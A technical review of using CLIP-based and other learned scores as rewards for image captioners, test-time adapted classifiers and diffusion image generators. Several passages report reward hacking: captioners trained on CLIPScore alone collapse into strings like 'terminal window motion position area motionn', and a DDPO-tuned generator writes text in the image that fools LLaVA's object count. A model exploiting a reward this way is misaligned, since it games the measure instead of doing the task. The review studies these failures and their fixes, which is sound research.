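CLIP similarity works well as a reward when training keeps the policy close to a model that already writes sensible text, and when CLIP recognises what the images show. After long training on CLIPScore alone, a captioner can produce strings of loosely related words that CLIP scores higher than normal sentences. CLIPScore is attractive as a reward because it needs no human captions, labels or preferences for the images. Researchers have used it to train captioners on whole datasets, and to adapt classifiers, search systems and captioners to one unlabelled input at a time.

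### Training a captioner on CLIPScore alone

Human captions in MSCOCO tend to mention only the most prominent objects, so a captioner trained to match them omits details that distinguish one image from another. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* replaced the CIDEr reward with CLIPScore to address this. The captioner first imitated human captions for 15 epochs and then trained on the reward for 25. For each image, it generated one caption greedily and another by beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. The greedy caption's score served as the baseline, as in self-critical sequence training. The proof that REINFORCE is unbiased assumes random sampling, so it doesn't strictly apply to beam search.

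The table compares the rewards. Recall@1 is the share of captions for which a retrieval model ranks the caption's own image first.

| Training reward | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 110.3 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| CLIPScore | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| CIDEr + CLIPScore | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| CLIPScore + grammar score | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% |
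| Human captions | | | 29.5% |

Using CLIPScore alone as the reward almost doubled recall, to well above the level of human captions, but CIDEr fell from 110.3 to 11.2. Part of that fall is harmless, because CIDEr gives no credit for correct details missing from the human captions. But most of it reflects worse captions, such as one of an airport that ends with "terminal window motion position area motionn". The retrieval model used to measure recall is itself a CLIP network, so the higher recall shows only that the captions contain information CLIP can use, which may not help a person.

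The same thing happened with a different captioner and a smaller scorer. In *L-CLIPScore*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2025) compressed CLIP to about a third of its parameters and used the result as a reward. Training on CIDEr gave a CIDEr score of 114.5, while training on the compressed CLIP's score gave a CIDEr score of 47.2, even though the compressed CLIP's score rose from 76.3 to 82.3. The captions repeated words for visible things and lost their sentence structure. Such captions can still score well because CLIP's contrastive loss does not directly penalise bad grammar. The competing texts in CLIP's training batches were mostly ordinary web captions, so training did little to lower the scores of repetitive captions.

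### Repairing the grammar

Cho and colleagues added a small network, the grammar head, on top of CLIP's text vector. It outputs a number g between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that a caption is grammatical. Its good examples are human captions, and its bad examples are copies with words repeated, removed, inserted, swapped or shuffled. The head and CLIP's text network train together on this task and on CLIP's original loss, while the image network stays fixed. The captioner's reward is then

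R = 2 × CLIPScore + g

Suppose a garbled caption has a CLIPScore of 0.86 and a g of 0.05, and a normal one has 0.80 and 0.95. The garbled caption scores higher on CLIPScore alone, but its combined reward is 1.77, compared with 2.55 for the normal caption.

This brought CIDEr back up to 71.0 and kept recall at 35.8%, still above the recall of human captions. The reward depends on human captions to train the grammar head, but it no longer compares a caption with a human one for the same image.

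Adding CIDEr to the reward also prevents the collapse, but loses much of CLIPScore's benefit. In the table, the mixed reward produces almost the same results as CIDEr alone, probably because CIDEr varies much more from caption to caption than CLIPScore does and so dominates the sum. The experiments with the compressed CLIP fit this explanation. A reward weighted 70% on the compressed score and 30% on CIDEr reached a CIDEr of 116.7, compared with 47.2 when CIDEr was left out of the reward.

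Cho and colleagues also asked people to compare captions for 50 images, with ten annotators per question. The annotators preferred the grammar version to the CIDEr-trained captioner by 51.0% to 30.8%, with the rest ties. They also preferred it to the captioner that only imitated human captions, by 49.0% to 41.8%. Cho and colleagues call both strong preferences, but only the first is convincing. A gap as large as the second would arise by chance about one time in eleven if all 500 judgements were independent, and more often if judgements of the same image tend to agree. When asked which captions better described relations between objects, annotators chose the grammar version and the imitation model about equally often, at 44.6% and 44.2%.

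In a further test, annotators listed the background, objects and relations in 1,000 images. The grammar version's captions contained 21.8% of the background words, compared with 13.1% for the CIDEr-trained captioner. The captioner trained on CLIPScore alone did nearly as well, at 20.8%, because this measure ignores word order. The grammar head therefore removed little of the extra detail that CLIPScore had added.

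### Rewarding captions that identify their image

CLIPScore looks at one image at a time, so a vague caption that fits many images can still score well. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, rewarded a captioner for helping a frozen CLIP find the right image among 100. If m(c, i) is CLIP's match between caption c and image i, the reward is

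R = log( exp(m(c, i)) / Σ_j exp(m(c, j)) )

where the sum runs over the correct image and 99 random others. If CLIP gives the correct image a probability of 0.5, the reward is −0.69, and at 0.9 it is −0.11. "A dog outdoors" earns little if the batch contains several dogs, while "a spotted dog in a red collar" may earn much more.

The main captioner was ClipCap, which feeds CLIP's image vector into the language model GPT-2. After training on MSCOCO, CLIP identified the correct image from ClipCap's captions 84.8% of the time, up from 74.2%. The rate for human captions was 76.3%. CIDEr on MSCOCO fell only slightly, from 108.6 to 105.4. On Conceptual Captions, a dataset of web images with the descriptions found next to them, it fell from 87.2 to 55.3.

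However, the tuning improved scores on other datasets. The MSCOCO score of a captioner trained on Conceptual Captions rose from 37.0 to 53.2, although the tuning used no human captions. Web descriptions are often vague or refer to things outside the picture, and Dessì and colleagues suggest that the tuning undoes this style. The adjectives most typical of the tuned captions were colours such as red, green and blue, whereas those most typical of the human captions included "new", "other" and "musical". The method also helped BLIP, which does not use CLIP to process the image, raising its CIDEr on the Flickr30K photographs from 70.6 to 74.8.

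The best evidence comes from a test in which human annotators saw a caption and ten similar images and chose the image it described. They were right 47.6% of the time with the tuned captions, 42.8% with human captions and 36.2% with the original captioner's. The human captions were web descriptions, which are a lower bar than captions written to identify an image. Still, the improvement over the original captioner shows that a CLIP reward can make captions more useful to people as well as to CLIP.

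Dessì and colleagues also tested how much the baseline matters. Retrieval accuracy was 34.3% without one, 97.4% when the baseline was the greedy caption's score, and 97.8% when it was a running mean of past rewards. Accuracy was probably so low without a baseline because the reward is a log-probability, which is never positive, so every update makes the caption the model has just written less likely. With random sampling these effects would balance on average, but this captioner always wrote its most probable caption during training, so the updates kept lowering that caption's probability.

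The form of the reward made much less difference. In a separate comparison, plain cosine similarity reached 85.2%, a reward of 1 for finding the image and 0 otherwise reached 85.3%, and the log-probability reached 86.2%. Making the task harder, by including ten close lookalikes among the 99 other images, lowered CIDEr on MSCOCO from 105.4 to 98.7 and retrieval accuracy on Conceptual Captions from 83.6% to 82.0%. Dessì and colleagues suspect that the captioner had started to fit the quirks of the frozen CLIP.

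Captioning research has since added rewards based on how well a caption serves another task. *Re³Cap* (2026) lists two: how closely a generator can rebuild the image from the caption, and how accurately a model can answer questions about the image after reading the caption.

### Adapting a classifier to one test image

Zhao and colleagues used CLIPScore for *test-time adaptation*, which adjusts a model to each new input without labels. Their method is called RLCF, for reinforcement learning with CLIP feedback. The policy is a smaller version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, and the scorer is a larger version, ViT-L/14. For one test image, the procedure is as follows:

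1. The system makes 64 views of the image with random crops and similar changes.
2. The policy classifies every view, and the system keeps the 10% with the lowest entropy, or about six. Low entropy means that the policy puts most of its probability on a few classes.
3. For each remaining view, the system takes the policy's three most probable classes, and the scorer computes the CLIPScore of each class name with the image.
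4. The system subtracts the mean of the three scores and updates the policy with REINFORCE.
5. After three such updates, the policy classifies the image, and its parameters return to their original values before the next one.

Suppose the policy ranks frog first, chameleon second and leaf third for a picture of a chameleon, and the scorer's cosines are 0.22, 0.27 and 0.20. The CLIPScores are then 0.55, 0.675 and 0.50. Subtracting their mean, 0.575, gives advantages of −0.025, 0.10 and −0.075, so the update raises the probability of "chameleon" and lowers the other two. An earlier method, test-time prompt tuning (TPT), has no scorer. It makes the policy more confident across the selected views, so it would tend to strengthen "frog", the policy's first choice.

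Classification doesn't strictly need REINFORCE. The list of classes is fixed and the scorer can rate all of them, so the system could compute the expected reward exactly and differentiate it, as in the example with three captions. But REINFORCE also works for captioning, where there are far too many possible outputs to score them all.

Zhao and colleagues tested two versions on four variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One version tunes four vectors in the text prompt, and the other tunes the policy's image network. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs that an older network misclassified, and the other three variants contain newly collected photographs, artistic renditions and sketches.

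| Method | ImageNet-A | Average of the four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without adaptation | 47.87% | 57.20% |
| TPT, prompt | 54.77% | 60.81% |
| RLCF, prompt | 65.45% | 68.33% |
| Distillation, image network | 66.39% | 66.76% |
| ATKD (improved distillation), image network | 70.66% | 68.72% |
| RLCF, image network | 73.71% | 71.69% |
| Scorer on its own | 68.82% | 69.97% |

Distillation trains the policy to copy the scorer's class probabilities. Zhao and colleagues explain RLCF's lead with an image of a dog. The policy's top three classes are dog, horse and tree, and the scorer's are cat, dog and horse. Distillation pulls the policy towards the scorer's mistake, "cat", but RLCF only uses the scorer to compare dog, horse and tree, and "dog" scores highest of these. The argument fails if "cat" is also among the policy's top three, because RLCF then rewards the mistake too. The paper's tables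 also lack a simple control for this explanation, which is to pick whichever of the policy's top three classes the scorer rates highest, without any training.

### How much of the gain comes from a better scorer?

RLCF with the image network raises accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.87% to 73.71%, but the scorer alone reaches 68.82%. The scorer is the fair baseline because anyone who can run RLCF can also run the scorer, which adds only about 0.03 seconds per image, while the whole procedure takes about 0.42 seconds on ImageNet-A. RLCF beats the scorer by 4.9 percentage points on ImageNet-A and 1.7 on average, but is slightly behind on sketches, at 57.10% to 57.84%. The prompt version is behind the scorer both on ImageNet-A and on average.

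Part of the remaining lead may come from the extra views. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ZERO in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*. This method takes a majority vote among the predictions from confident views, without updating the model. It raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 47.87% to 56.08%. If voting also helped the larger CLIP, it could remove much of RLCF's 4.9-point lead.

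An appendix to the RLCF paper compares different scorers. In these experiments, the policy starts from a prompt learned on 16 labelled ImageNet photographs per class, which gives it an average accuracy of 59.28% before adaptation.

| Scorer | Scorer's own average | Policy after RLCF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RN50×4, a weaker CLIP | 52.55% | 60.28% | 1.0 |
| ViT-B/16, same as the policy | 57.20% | 64.12% | 4.8 |
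| ViT-L/14 | 69.97% | 70.34% | 11.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that RLCF is robust to the choice of reward model. The policy improved with all three reward models, but the gain with the strongest was eleven times the gain with the weakest. They also point out that RLCF beats TPT, which averaged 62.84%, even when the policy's own network is the scorer. But TPT made one update in that comparison, while RLCF made three. With three updates each, TPT scored 60.13% on ImageNet-A and RLCF scored 61.66%, so a scorer no stronger than the policy adds little to training for confidence alone.

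These test sets also provide little evidence about domains that CLIP handles poorly, because the domain shift affects the policy much more than the scorer. The images look unusual, but they show ImageNet classes, such as common animals and household objects, and the larger CLIP recognises between 58% and 85% of them.

### Retrieval and captioning at test time

Zhao and colleagues applied the same reward to image search. The policy ranks the candidates for a query, the scorer rates the top 12 to 20, and eight updates change only the network that processes the query. In finding an image's caption on MSCOCO, RLCF ranked the correct result first 59.1% of the time, up from 52.5%, compared with 56.2% for the scorer alone and 57.0% for distillation. In finding the image that matches a caption, the figures were 37.3% for RLCF, 36.1% for the scorer and 37.6% for distillation.

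RLCF beats its scorer in the retrieval experiments, which use no extra views of the query, so extra views cannot explain the gain. This supports the claim that the method combines knowledge from the two networks. RLCF's advantage over distillation is less consistent, since distillation was slightly ahead in one retrieval direction on MSCOCO. However, distillation was sensitive to the number of updates, falling from 37.6% to 34.6% when updates increased from three to five.

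For captioning, RLCF tuned ClipCap on one image at a time. Beam search generated ten candidate captions, and their mean CLIPScore was the baseline. Four updates changed only the small network that connects CLIP's image vector to the language model. The captioner had been trained on MSCOCO. On NoCaps images containing only objects missing from MSCOCO, CIDEr rose from 54.6 to 63.8, and on Flickr30K it rose from 49.3 to 56.6.

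This is better evidence for CLIP as a reward than the classification results, because the captions are evaluated with CIDEr, which does not use CLIP, and the gain depends much less on a larger scorer. With ViT-B/16 as the scorer, the same network that supplies the captioner's image vectors, CIDEr on the new objects still reached 62.0. The captioner had not learned to name these objects from MSCOCO, but CLIP's web training data included many of them, and the reward helped bring CLIP's knowledge of them into the captions.

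### Why was CLIPScore enough on its own?

Using CLIPScore as a reward ruined Cho and colleagues' captions but improved Zhao and colleagues'. Zhao and colleagues credit their sampling method and their baseline, which is the mean score of the candidates instead of the greedy caption's score. The baseline is unlikely to be the main reason. With random samples, a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged, so it cannot make CLIPScore favour grammatical sentences. Both methods use beam search instead, so a small effect is possible, but Dessì and colleagues found almost no difference between two baselines in long training.

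A better explanation is that RLCF barely changes the captioner. The language model stays frozen, so the candidates are ordinary sentences and CLIPScore is only used to choose between them. Optimisers like the one used here change each parameter by roughly the learning rate per update, so four updates at a rate of 0.000002 change a parameter by at most about 0.000008 before it is reset to its starting value. The captioner that collapsed under the compressed CLIP's score trained for 25 epochs at a rate of 0.00001, so a single update could change it more than a whole RLCF adaptation. The problem cannot arise in classification, because every possible output is a correctly spelled class name.

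Resetting is not essential. Dessì and colleagues trained for 20 epochs on MSCOCO without resets and saw no repeated words or broken grammar. They attribute this to starting from a fluent pretrained model, though their low learning rate of 0.0000001 may also have helped. The captioners that collapsed had learned to write only from MSCOCO captions, so they were less fluent when reinforcement learning began. None of these papers changes one factor at a time, so the relative importance of pretraining, learning rate and resets remains unclear. A useful experiment would be to repeat Cho and colleagues' long training with a pretrained language model and a much smaller learning rate.

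Resetting the model between images may matter more for classifiers. When Huang and colleagues let TPT's updates accumulate from image to image, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended around 3%. TPT learns from its own confidence, so early mistakes reinforce themselves. A separate scorer should slow this, but the policy would still accumulate the scorer's errors.

### Later tests of RLCF

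Other groups have since rerun RLCF and obtained very different results. Besides Huang and colleagues, they include Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), whose *The Illusion of Progress?* compared 15 adaptation methods under common settings, and Li, Zhang and Yuan (2026), whose *GRPO-TTA* used RLCF as the baseline for a new method. All three groups also ran tests on ten more specialised datasets, covering subjects such as flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite photographs.

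| Rerun | Policy | Four ImageNet variants | Ten other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GRPO-TTA* | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.20% → 69.62% | 64.59% → 66.01% |
| Huang and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 57.20% → 58.11% | 63.76% → 64.59% |
| Sheng and colleagues | CLIP ResNet-50 | 40.70% → 44.17% | 55.84% → 57.07% |
| Sheng and colleagues | SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.34% → 62.92% | 73.89% → 68.94% |

The first two rows start from the same policy, but RLCF gains 12.4 points in one and 0.9 in the other. A difference in scorers could explain much of this gap, since the original appendix also reports a gain of about one point with a weak scorer. Huang and colleagues also found that minimising entropy worked better than the CLIP reward when both used the same views. This result is expected when the scorer is no better than the policy, so it is weak evidence against using a stronger scorer.

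SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained with a different loss, got worse on all five ImageNet test sets, including the original, when tuned with a CLIP reward. Its starting accuracy on ImageNet was 75.69%, above the 73.44% of the larger CLIP in Zhao and colleagues' paper, so a CLIP scorer can do little to improve it there. Its drop on ImageNet-A, from 45.05% to 42.23%, is harder to explain, because the larger CLIP reaches 68.82% on that set. Either the scorer was weaker than the larger CLIP, or the settings recommended for CLIP did not suit SigLIP. In both cases, a fixed CLIP reward can do harm when the policy changes and nobody checks the scorer against the new one.

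*GRPO-TTA* keeps the CLIPScore reward and replaces REINFORCE with GRPO. It takes the policy's top four classes as the group and makes one update to the image network before resetting. As in *DeepSeekMath*, a single update leaves nothing to clip, so the method amounts to REINFORCE with standardised advantages. The paper also adds a *dispersion reward*, the distance between a class's cosine s and the group's mean m:

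r = 2.5 × s + |s − m|

Classes far below the mean also get a bonus, but this never changes the order of the classes. The reward always increases with s, by 3.5 per unit above the mean and 1.5 per unit below it, so the extra term mainly strengthens the push towards the best matches.

The method averaged 70.73% on the four ImageNet variants, compared with 69.62% for RLCF with one update. Zhao and colleagues reported 71.69% for RLCF with three updates, so the method's advantage here is speed and may disappear when RLCF has more time. The improvement was larger on the ten other datasets, where the method scored 70.45% and RLCF 66.01%. The method still reached 69.71% without the dispersion reward, so most of that improvement comes from elsewhere. The paper does not name the CLIP network that supplies the reward, which makes it hard to tell how much the new algorithm contributed.

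*Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) reports a smaller improvement. It replaced the entropy loss in its own method with CLIPScore from ViT-L/14, and this version beat RLCF by 0.36 points on average with the same policy, scorer and number of updates. The paper attributes its strong results to the larger model's feedback.

The ten specialised datasets come closer than the ImageNet variants to testing the reward where CLIP is weak, and RLCF gains much less on them. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs, accuracy with RLCF fell from 50.42% to 45.15% in the *GRPO-TTA* rerun, while Huang and colleagues found almost no change, from 42.02% to 42.38%. *GRPO-TTA* reached 58.89%, so a CLIPScore reward can still help on such images, but less reliably. An alternative is to train a scorer for the task. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Esmaeilkhani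 and Latecki (2026) trained a judge once on labelled data from the original domain. On new domains, it was a more reliable reward than agreement among the policy's own answers.

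## For image generators, is it better to use policy gradients or to differentiate the reward?

Differentiating the reward is usually better when its gradient is accurate and the computation fits in memory. In the most direct comparison, *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that on images, methods that used the reward's gradient reached higher rewards in less time than methods that used only scores, and led on three of five held-out measures. Policy gradients and related methods are still necessary for rewards that have no gradient, such as OCR accuracy. The best of these methods also raised the reward more on video, where the reward's gradient was inaccurate and took a lot of memory to compute.

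### DDPO: each denoising step is an action

REINFORCE needs the log-probability of each output. A diffusion model can't easily compute this for a finished image, because many denoising paths can lead to the same image. Black and colleagues avoided the problem with denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), which uses the probability of each denoising step instead.

Let c be the prompt, x_T the initial noise and x_0 the finished image. At each step the network predicts a mean μ_θ(x_t, c, t), and the sampler adds Gaussian noise of a known size σ_t:

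p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = N(μ_θ(x_t, c, t), σ_t² I)

N is the normal distribution, and I means that every value in the image gets its own independent noise. Apart from a constant, the log-probability of the step is −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖² / (2σ_t²), which is easy to compute and differentiate. The log-probability of a whole path is the sum over its steps, just as a caption's is the sum over its words. Only the finished image receives a reward, so the log-derivative identity gives

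∇J(θ) = E[ r(x_0, c) Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Suppose the network predicts a mean of 0.50 for one value in the image, σ_t is 0.10, and the sampler draws 0.58. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to the mean is (0.58 − 0.50)/0.10² = 8. If the finished image scores 0.2 above the baseline, the update pushes the mean up with a strength of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6. If it scores 0.2 below, the update pushes the mean down just as strongly. The same advantage applies to every value at every step, so it takes many images to find out which random changes helped.

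The method uses little memory. Each term in the sum treats x_t as fixed, so training can backpropagate through one denoising step at a time, and it never backpropagates through the scorer.

Black and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps and 256 images per round. They normalised rewards with a running mean and standard deviation for each prompt. One version of DDPO makes a single REINFORCE update per round, and another makes four updates using PPO's importance ratio and clipping. The second version did slightly better.

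The policy has to include everything the sampler does. Stable Diffusion relies on *classifier-free guidance*, which combines a prediction that uses the prompt with one that ignores it, so that the image follows the prompt more closely. In experiments with reward-weighted regression, Black and colleagues found that performance fell quickly after the first round when they tuned only the prediction that uses the prompt. They fixed this by training on the combined prediction.

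### Four rewards and what they produced

Two of the rewards depend on the size of the image's JPEG file, one favouring small files and the other large ones. A third is the LAION aesthetic score. For the fourth, the vision-language model LLaVA describes the image, and the text metric BERTScore measures how much of the prompt's meaning the description covers. This reward for following the prompt needs no new human labels.

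Training for small files removed backgrounds and smoothed the animals, while training for large files added sharp edges and fine noise. Training for the aesthetic reward turned natural-looking pictures into artistic drawings. Black and colleagues used only 45 common animals as prompts for this reward, but the style carried over to other animals and, less strongly, to everyday objects.

For the LLaVA reward, the prompts combined the same animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. The images came to match the prompts much better, but they also became more like cartoons, although the prompts didn't specify that style. Before training, the model never succeeded on some prompts, such as "a dolphin riding a bike". Training on such a prompt alone would probably never have helped, because none of its images would have earned a useful reward. The model improved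 on these prompts by learning from the others.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression on the two file-size rewards and the aesthetic score. For the regression, they tried both exponential weights and training on only the best 10% of samples. DDPO reached clearly higher rewards on all three tasks for the same number of scored images. One reason is that reward-weighted regression weights the usual denoising loss by reward. That loss is only a bound on an image's log-likelihood, so the method optimises the expected reward very approximately. DDPO instead uses the exact probability of each denoising step.

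DDPO also had fresher data, since it drew new samples after every 256 images, while regression did so after every 10,000. When Black and colleagues made regression draw new samples more often, this improved its results up to a point and then made them worse. Regression never caught up with DDPO, so fresher data doesn't explain the whole difference.

An appendix reports that when training went too far, the model rewarded for large image files produced only noise. With prompts that asked for a number of animals, the model learned to write the number in the picture instead of drawing that many. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles, and the text led LLaVA to judge that there were six. Black and colleagues knew of no general way to prevent such exploits. For their example images, they picked by eye the last checkpoint before quality declined.

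They also trained a model on ImageReward and checked it with the LAION score. For one of four prompts, "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to drop within 25,000 scored images.

### Flow-GRPO: adding randomness to a deterministic sampler

DDPO needs a sampler that adds noise at each step, and flow-matching models normally use one that doesn't. During training, these models mix an image x_0 with pure noise x_1 to get x_t = (1 − t)x_0 + t x_1, and the network learns to predict the velocity v = x_1 − x_0. To generate an image, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step of size Δ:

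x_{t−Δ} = x_t − vΔ

In a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines every later step, so the steps have no probabilities that depend smoothly on the model's parameters. REINFORCE cannot be applied directly because it differentiates the log-probabilities of those steps.

In *Flow-GRPO*, Liu and colleagues replaced this sampler with a random one that produces the same distribution of images. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) gives the update, which for steps from noise towards the image is

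x_{t−Δ} = x_t − vΔ − (σ_t²/2t) n̂ Δ + σ_t √Δ ε

Here n̂ = x_t + (1 − t)v is the network's estimate of the noise already in the image, and ε is fresh random noise. The new terms replace a little of the old noise with fresh noise.

For example, at t = 0.5 the image contains noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If σ_t²Δ is 0.01, the third term lowers this to 0.49, and the last term adds noise with a variance of 0.01. The variances of independent noises add, so the new standard deviation is √(0.49² + 0.01) = 0.5001, almost unchanged. In general, as the steps shrink, the distributions of the random and deterministic samplers converge at every noise level. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) traces this result to the Fokker-Planck equation, which describes how the distribution of a random process changes over time.

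Each step is now Gaussian, so DDPO's formula applies. Flow-GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt, computes GRPO's advantage from their scores and uses it at every step. *AdaGRPO* (2026) writes the objective with a separate clipped ratio and KL penalty for each step. The two policies compared in the penalty add the same amount of noise, so the penalty at a step is proportional to the squared distance between their predicted means.

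Image models use much narrower clipping ranges than PPO's usual 0.2. DDPO used 0.0001, and Lin and colleagues used 0.003 to 0.004 for their version of Flow-GRPO on images. That version computes the ratio from the log-probability averaged over all 65,536 values of the compressed image, so a ratio of 1.003 corresponds to a factor of about 10^85 in the probability of the whole step. The averaged ratio is therefore not a true importance weight, although clipping it still limits the update.

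Liu and colleagues found that too little randomness greatly slowed training. Other methods make less of the path random. *FlowSE-GRPO* (2026), which cleans up noisy speech, adds randomness only in a window of early steps and trains only on those steps. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) skips the conversion and keeps the deterministic sampler.

Flow-GRPO made large gains on rewards that have no gradient. Luo, Hu and colleagues (2026) reproduce its results in *TDM-R1*. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that checks object counts, colours and positions, raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The held-out aesthetic score fell only from 5.39 to 5.25, and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03.

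### DRaFT and ReFL: backpropagating from the score to the model

A reward-gradient method treats the sampler, the decoder and the scorer as one long function and differentiates all of it:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇_θ r(sample(θ, c, x_T), c) ]

Differentiating the reward means backpropagating from the score through the scorer to the pixels, through the decoder to the compressed image, and through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. The resulting gradient shows how to change each value in the image to raise the score, whereas a policy gradient uses only one number per image, the score itself.

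Backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every layer, so going through 50 denoising steps takes roughly 50 times the memory of one step. Clark and colleagues made this practical in DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning) with two standard techniques. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. *Gradient checkpointing* stores only the noisy image at the start of each step and recomputes the rest when needed.

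Backpropagating through all 50 steps turned out not even to be desirable. DRaFT-K backpropagates through only the last K steps, and with K = 1 (DRaFT-1) it doesn't need checkpointing. DRaFT-LV also uses only the last step, but it twice adds fresh noise to the finished image and denoises it again, which gives extra gradient estimates without generating new images. It learned about twice as fast as DRaFT-1, with about 10% more computation per update.

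ReFL, the method introduced with ImageReward, stops the sampler at a random point near the end, predicts the finished image in a single step and backpropagates through that step. It therefore scores a predicted image, whereas DRaFT scores the finished one. Clark and colleagues trained a model with each method for 10,000 updates, using HPSv2 as the reward.

The table compares the tuned models with the original Stable Diffusion 1.4.

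| Method | Denoising steps in the gradient | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | | 0.270 |
| DRaFT-50 | All 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | Last 30 | 0.312 |
| DRaFT-10 | Last 10 | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-5 | Last 5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-1 | Last 1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | Last 1, with extra noise samples | 0.354 |
| ReFL | One jump from a random late step | 0.343 |

Gradients taken through many sampling steps did worse because they tended to explode. Each step multiplies the derivative by another factor, so the product can become huge. Limiting the gradient's size helped DRaFT-50, but it still did worse than the versions that used fewer steps.

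Training through only the last step can change more than fine details, because all steps share the same network and the changes affect every step. When Clark and colleagues used the tuned weights for only the last few steps, the images barely changed. Clear differences appeared only when they used the tuned weights for at least 10 to 20 steps.

DRaFT learned more than 200 times faster than DDPO on the LAION score. Clark and colleagues compared it with corrected DDPO results, because DDPO's original aesthetic experiments had a bug. Corrected DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. The comparison covers only the score used in training, on 45 simple prompts.

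Part of the gain is specific to the scorer. Training a model with DRaFT-1 on PickScore raised its HPSv2 score to 0.288, a gain less than a quarter as large as that from training on HPSv2 itself. This transfer looks modest for two scorers that both come from CLIP and human preferences, though Clark and colleagues describe the transfer between rewards as fairly good.

### A direct comparison on images

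Lin and colleagues compared seven methods using the same code, starting model and reward. The model was a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that generates an image in four steps. Each round used 24 images for each of 48 prompts, and the reward was the sum of CLIPScore, HPSv2 and PickScore.

Five methods use only scores, which they turn into group advantages. FewStepGRPO adapts Flow-GRPO to four-step models. The two AWM methods weight a denoising loss by the advantage, and the two NFT methods train the model towards good images and away from bad ones. The prefixes MeanFlow and DMD refer to two ways of estimating the velocity, and the DMD versions train an extra network to do this.

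The other two methods, ReFL and FewStepOPSD, use the reward's gradient. The versions here compute the gradient of the score with respect to the compressed image, move the image a short distance in that direction, and train the model to produce the improved image. They do not backpropagate through the sampler. FewStepOPSD also moves the image in the opposite direction to make a worse copy, and trains the model away from that copy.

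| Method | Training reward | Aesthetic | HPSv3 | ImageReward | OCR accuracy | GenEval2 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1.450 | 5.36 | 10.30 | 1.113 | 0.507 | 0.363 | |
| FewStepGRPO | 1.461 | 5.80 | 11.58 | 1.193 | 0.382 | 0.379 | 47.0 |
| MeanFlowAWM | 1.477 | 5.92 | 12.59 | 1.265 | 0.413 | 0.363 | 47.2 |
| DMDAWM | 1.498 | 5.86 | 13.10 | 1.272 | 0.424 | 0.353 | 33.8 |
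| MeanFlowNFT | 1.509 | 6.04 | 13.23 | 1.385 | 0.461 | 0.407 | 48.3 |
| DMDNFT | 1.519 | 5.98 | 13.49 | 1.343 | 0.448 | 0.412 | 36.2 |
| FewStepOPSD | 1.641 | 5.91 | 13.06 | 1.476 | 0.493 | 0.463 | 29.8 |
| ReFL | 1.623 | 5.89 | 13.24 | 1.469 | 0.546 | 0.452 | 24.3 |

The results are for 400 rounds on eight GPUs. The metrics listed between the training reward and the hours were not used for training. HPSv3 is a newer preference scorer, and GenEval2 is GenEval's successor. The reward-gradient methods raised the training reward by 0.17 to 0.19, compared with 0.07 for the best score-only method. They also led on ImageReward, OCR accuracy and GenEval2, while the NFT methods led on the aesthetic score and HPSv3.

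Computing the reward gradient raised the time for generating and scoring images from about 78 seconds per round to between 175 and 225. But the reward-gradient methods then made one pass over the images instead of four, so their updates took about 44 seconds instead of 223 to 355. This saving depends on the methods' design as well as on the gradient.

Each result comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. FewStepGRPO's weak result is also weak evidence about how Flow-GRPO performs on ordinary models with many steps, where it made much larger gains.

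The gap arises partly because the reward is a sum of three scores. All five score-only methods slightly lowered CLIPScore, from 0.289 to between 0.279 and 0.285, while the reward-gradient methods raised it to 0.317 and 0.322. (These values suggest that Lin and colleagues left out CLIPScore's usual factor of 2.5.) Images for the same prompt differed in CLIPScore by only about 0.01, so it had little influence on which images got a high total. Captioners had a similar problem when CIDEr dominated a reward that also included CLIPScore. The reward gradient includes a term for each score, even one that varies little between samples.

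Score-only methods can raise CLIPScore when it is the only reward. MeanFlowNFT raised it to 0.308 this way, and to 0.325 with 72 images per prompt. But HPSv2 and PickScore stopped improving, the aesthetic score fell by 0.64–0.98, and OCR accuracy fell by 0.18–0.19.

### When the reward has no gradient

Lin and colleagues also trained the four-step model to draw legible text, with OCR accuracy as the reward. ReFL and FewStepOPSD could not run because this reward has no gradient. MeanFlowNFT was the quickest of the other five methods, raising accuracy from 0.498 to 0.850 in 100 rounds. FewStepGRPO reached only 0.776 after 200 rounds.

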